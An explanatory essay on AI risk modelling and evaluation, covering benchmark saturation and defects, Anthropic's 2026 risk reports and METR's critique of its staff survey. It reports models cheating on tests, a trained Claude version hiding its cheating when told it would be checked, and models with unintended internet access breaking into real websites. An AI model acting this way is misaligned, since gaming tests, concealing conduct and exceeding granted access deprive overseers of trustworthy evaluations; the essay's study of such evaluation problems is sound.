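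Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the SaferAI method, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that safety cases can't replace risk models. A safety case supports a claim about one system, and doesn't aim to list every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They would use the risk model's results as evidence in the safety case. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, because a prediction that AI will increase attacks tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a prediction that it will increase them "significantly". But Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise.

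Feakins and colleagues can reply that a developer has to choose its training data long before it has a model to test, so a hazard log can help with that choice but a benchmark score comes too late. They accept that a safety case can become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already made. A risk model can be misused in the same way.

The two approaches are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all use fixed requirements for unacceptable events alongside probabilities for other risks. They recommend the same for AI, but concede that AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees, because developers train a model on data instead of designing its inner workings part by part. A developer can still restrict who uses a model and watch for misuse without knowing how likely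 misuse is, much as a reactor owner builds a containment structure regardless of the calculated chance of a core melt.

### What the EU asks for, and what developers promise

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate "systemic" risks. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them. The estimate can be a risk score, a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution, and it can be expressed in words, bands or numbers. One developer can therefore call a risk "moderate" while another publishes a range of losses in euros, and a regulator would have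 trouble telling which model was more dangerous.

AI developers usually set their risk limits by what a model can do rather than by the probability of harm. American aviation rules, by contrast, require failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer's limit might be whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, and two careful evaluators could see the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives figures for the size of a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but not for the probability that a developer may accept.

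A numerical limit would make developers easier to compare, but it would give them the same incentive to understate risk as the German banks that estimated their own borrowers' risk. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Workshop participants added that nobody paid to help with a developer's risk model should audit it. Even an independent auditor would find some choices hard to challenge. In the extortion example, a developer could cut the chance of exceeding $1 billion from 20% to 7% just by assuming that the errors are independent, and the auditor would have little data to disprove that assumption.

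## What do AI developers rely on when their tests stop measuring risk?

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that most of its tests of whether a model could do AI research no longer produced useful results. It still had to rate the danger from its newest model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### Full marks, faulty tests and cheating

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer shows differences between them. Suppose the hardest task on a programming test would take a skilled person eight hours. A model that can handle ten-hour tasks and one that can handle hundred-hour tasks will both score close to 100%. The score still shows that they can do eight-hour tasks, but it puts no upper limit on their abilities. A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs that limit. If analysts take their risk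 estimates from a curve of test scores, as in SaferAI's method, both models get the same estimate.

A test can have defects that make its scores wrong even when models score well below the maximum. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers have used to compare models' coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and remembering problems from training raises it, but these errors may not cancel out, and the total score doesn't show how large either one is.

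*Gaming* means getting a score without the ability the test is supposed to measure, or hiding an ability the test would otherwise reveal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating.

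In a simpler example, the counting matters when a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40.

| How the tester counts the 20 cheated tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 40 out of 100, or 40% |
| Not at all | 40 out of 80, or 50% |
| As successes | 60 out of 100, or 60% |

The risk depends partly on whether the model could have solved those 20 tasks without cheating, and the cheated attempts don't show that. Leaving the tasks out assumes they were no harder for the model than the rest, but a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't do.

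The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat by rewarding it for getting high scores by any means. The model then cheated in situations unlike those in its training, and it often tried to hide this when told that someone would check. On one coding test, it cheated much less if the instructions described the exercise as a test for cheating, while the version from before this training cheated about equally often either way. A developer who measured cheating only with openly labelled tests would therefore have overestimated the trained model's honesty.

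Developers can game a test too, for example by training a model on similar problems or by reporting the best of several attempts. This is adversarial Goodhart if they do it to get a better result, but they may also train on a test by accident.

Each problem needs its own remedy. Harder tasks help with saturation, but they may also make a model more likely to cheat. Repairing the faulty checks in SWE-bench would make its scores more accurate, but it wouldn't help when a model has memorized the answers. To detect cheating, someone has to read what the model did rather than rely on its score.

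### Opus 4.6 and the entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers several possible catastrophes. In one, AI models automate research and development so thoroughly that technology advances faster than people can manage. A country could gain a sudden military lead, or AI systems with dangerous goals could use the new technology. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low".

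It argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate research in any important field. It used AI research as an early proxy for the others, because that was the field it understood best, and compared the model with an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The evidence came from five sources:

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 on average |
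| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on smaller versions of Anthropic's research projects | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it met the threshold |
| Trend in performance from model to model | Roughly steady progress over the past year, held with low confidence |

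Only the SWE-bench result looks like a clear limit on the model's ability, and defects in the benchmark could explain much of it. If the 45 problems had faulty checks as often as those OpenAI audited, about 27 of them would be unreliable. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would solve 18, fewer than Opus 4.6 did. The share of faulty problems among the 45 could be lower, since OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. But a developer can't treat a failed problem as evidence of weakness until someone has checked that the problem is fair.

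The person who designed the tests used judgment to set 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out that the model could replace a junior researcher. The model's score of 0.613 doesn't prove that it could, but it meant Anthropic needed another reason to believe that the model was less capable than a junior researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked 16 people whether better tools and software around the model could make it a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people first chose a different one. Anthropic contacted those five again and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants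 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises almost every part of this procedure. The most serious problem is that the lowest answer covered too wide a range. Someone who thought the chance of crossing a danger threshold was 45% and someone who thought it was one in a thousand would both have ticked the same box. All 16 people could have believed that the chance was 40%, which few people would call very low, and the result would have looked the same.

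Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can also distort the count, even if nobody puts pressure on them. Suppose four of the 16 think the replacement is likely and 12 think it isn't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people will then have ticked "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company goes back to only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and counts three people who think the replacement is likely. It misses the fourth, who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. Going back to all 16 would have given the correct count of four.

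METR was more concerned that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of what they said. One of them never directly answered the question. METR (2026) originally objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no, but removed the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

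The wording may have influenced the answers too. The survey's introduction described it as one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a level that would require stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff who did expect to see them had to contradict the question.

Sixteen people are also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had immediately said no, as many as 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still measure only what staff believe. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had led it to doubt that people judge this effect accurately. The survey gives some reason for doubt too, because participants' estimates of how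 much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect different jobs, but some is probably guesswork. Not all participants had used the final version of the model.

The survey did produce some useful explanations. Staff said that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also thought it was poor at changing its plans when it learned something new. Other researchers can test these explanations by giving the model such a task, but they can't test an answer of "unlikely" that comes with no reasons in the same way.

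### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had its own test results for the model, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without this outside evidence.

Months of public use provide good evidence about a model already on sale, but this evidence comes too late for the decision to release it and is unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally. METR began its official review on 6 March and gave Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had developed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply.

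METR also found gaps in the argument that better tests would not have closed. Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace researchers completely, but research could speed up dangerously before that. Suppose carrying out experiments takes 90% of researchers' time and choosing what to study takes the other 10%. If AI does the experiments ten times faster, a project takes this share of its former time:

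0.10 + 0.90 / 10 = 0.19

Research would then go about five times as fast, even with people still making every decision about its direction. An entry-level researcher's ability to plan a vague project would have little to do with this danger.

Anthropic also needed to defend its proxy better. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before weapons research or cyberwarfare, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued for this. It could, for example, have compared models with human experts in each field.

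### How the ratings changed by August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to the middle of July. The ratings were less reassuring:

| Risk | February rating | Change in August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models, which the August report treats as misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Raised to low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
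| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic now thought the risk in February had been low |

The rating for automated research comes from Benzinga (2026). Whether it went up depends on which part of the February report one compares it with. Anthropic wrote "very low" in the summary and overall assessment, but "low for the time being" in the discussion of the model's abilities. Press accounts of the other changes also shortened "very low but not negligible" to "very low". The ratings are so close together that a few words can determine whether the risk appears to have risen or stayed the same.

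According to Benzinga, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer measured gains in ability. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products.

Anthropic now sets its warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress due to automated AI research. This answers METR's objection that research could speed up before AI replaced anyone. But to know whether the pace has doubled, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic plots its models' scores on a capability index over time, and Mythos was several months ahead of the trend. The company thinks AI assistance did not cause this jump. If it is wrong, it may also be wrong about how close it is to the threshold.

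Anthropic has also built a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. To avoid immediate saturation, Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, a later model called Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

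The new test leaves room to measure improvement, but the 85% is a judgment, like the 0.6 in February. The capability index gives a different impression of Model 2, which was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. thezvi equates that lead with roughly a month of progress, but he suspects that the index underestimates a model built for internal work. Someone worried about automated research might reasonably give more weight to CoBench, since it uses that kind of work.

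### A rating raised for uncertainty

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" because it had become less certain, not because of a test score. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Raising the rating for this reason is much like making the allowance that Ord and colleagues recommend for the chance that an argument is wrong, except that Anthropic did not put a number on it.

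The incidents gave Anthropic good reason to be less certain, because part of the case for safety is that it monitors its models and would notice serious misbehaviour. As thezvi points out, its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

The weapons rating changed for a different reason. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges.

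When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people hired to attack the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clear misuse. But the February report hadn't considered these platforms. No test of the model's knowledge of biology would have revealed the omission, because it concerned who could use the model without a filter. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

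### Who checks the judgment?

Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, so readers can't tell whether a more critical review would have appeared. Anthropic did not ask for any redactions. METR wants companies in future reviews to have the right to remove sensitive details, but no general veto.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on how to select outside reviewers and what access to give them. Anthropic did ask a copy of Mythos 5 to review a draft, with access to internal messages and documents. The model took 24 minutes and called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but it judged one part more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that Anthropic had removed all details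 of an important incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. The review was worthwhile because few outsiders would get such access, but a model has an obvious conflict of interest in assessing the dangers of models like itself, and it might not report a fault it shared with them.

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the organization evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, so it could look for cheating directly instead of relying on summaries of a company's survey. But METR still had to decide how to count the cheating it found, and the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. Outside testing and outside review therefore work best together, because a reviewer can ask why a developer used one of those estimates and ignored the others.

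The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. Anthropic may have looked harder for problems or disclosed more than its rivals, but readers could easily conclude that it is the more dangerous company. A developer that publishes only its final rating gives outsiders much less to criticise.

### Questions that can turn out wrong

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for a chance below 1% or a space to enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long participants had used the model and what access they had. These changes would take little effort, and the percentages would let a company learn whose estimates to trust among its staff.

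Suppose a company asks every three months whether a model will complete a specified week-long research project without help by the next survey. One researcher says 45% each time and another says 1%. If no model succeeds in two years, the first researcher's estimates look much too high. Treating the eight periods as independent, the chance of no success would have been:

0.55⁸ ≈ 0.008

With the February survey's answer options, both researchers would have ticked "below 50%" eight times and looked equally accurate. The company would also have to define success before asking, so that nobody could later say they had been thinking of an easier threshold. A good record on these questions would be better evidence than a job title that someone can predict a catastrophe, but it wouldn't be proof, for the same reason that doing well on Cooke's seed questions about small fires shows little about whether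 an expert can predict large ones.

Staff should also write down their reasons before they know how their colleagues answered. If a researcher's reason is that the model can't revise a plan, the company knows to ask her again when a later model can. METR suggested tracking other early signs, such as how efficiently new methods use computing power and how much a company spends on each part of its research. A company could notice a change in these before its staff agreed that anything had happened.

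Recorded reasons are less useful if the threshold later changes. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" people trying to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. By August it asked whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since a threshold that catches harmless models is not very useful. But thezvi argues that a company should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when one of its models is about to break it. A company could make such changes easier to judge by rating each model under both the old and new wording.
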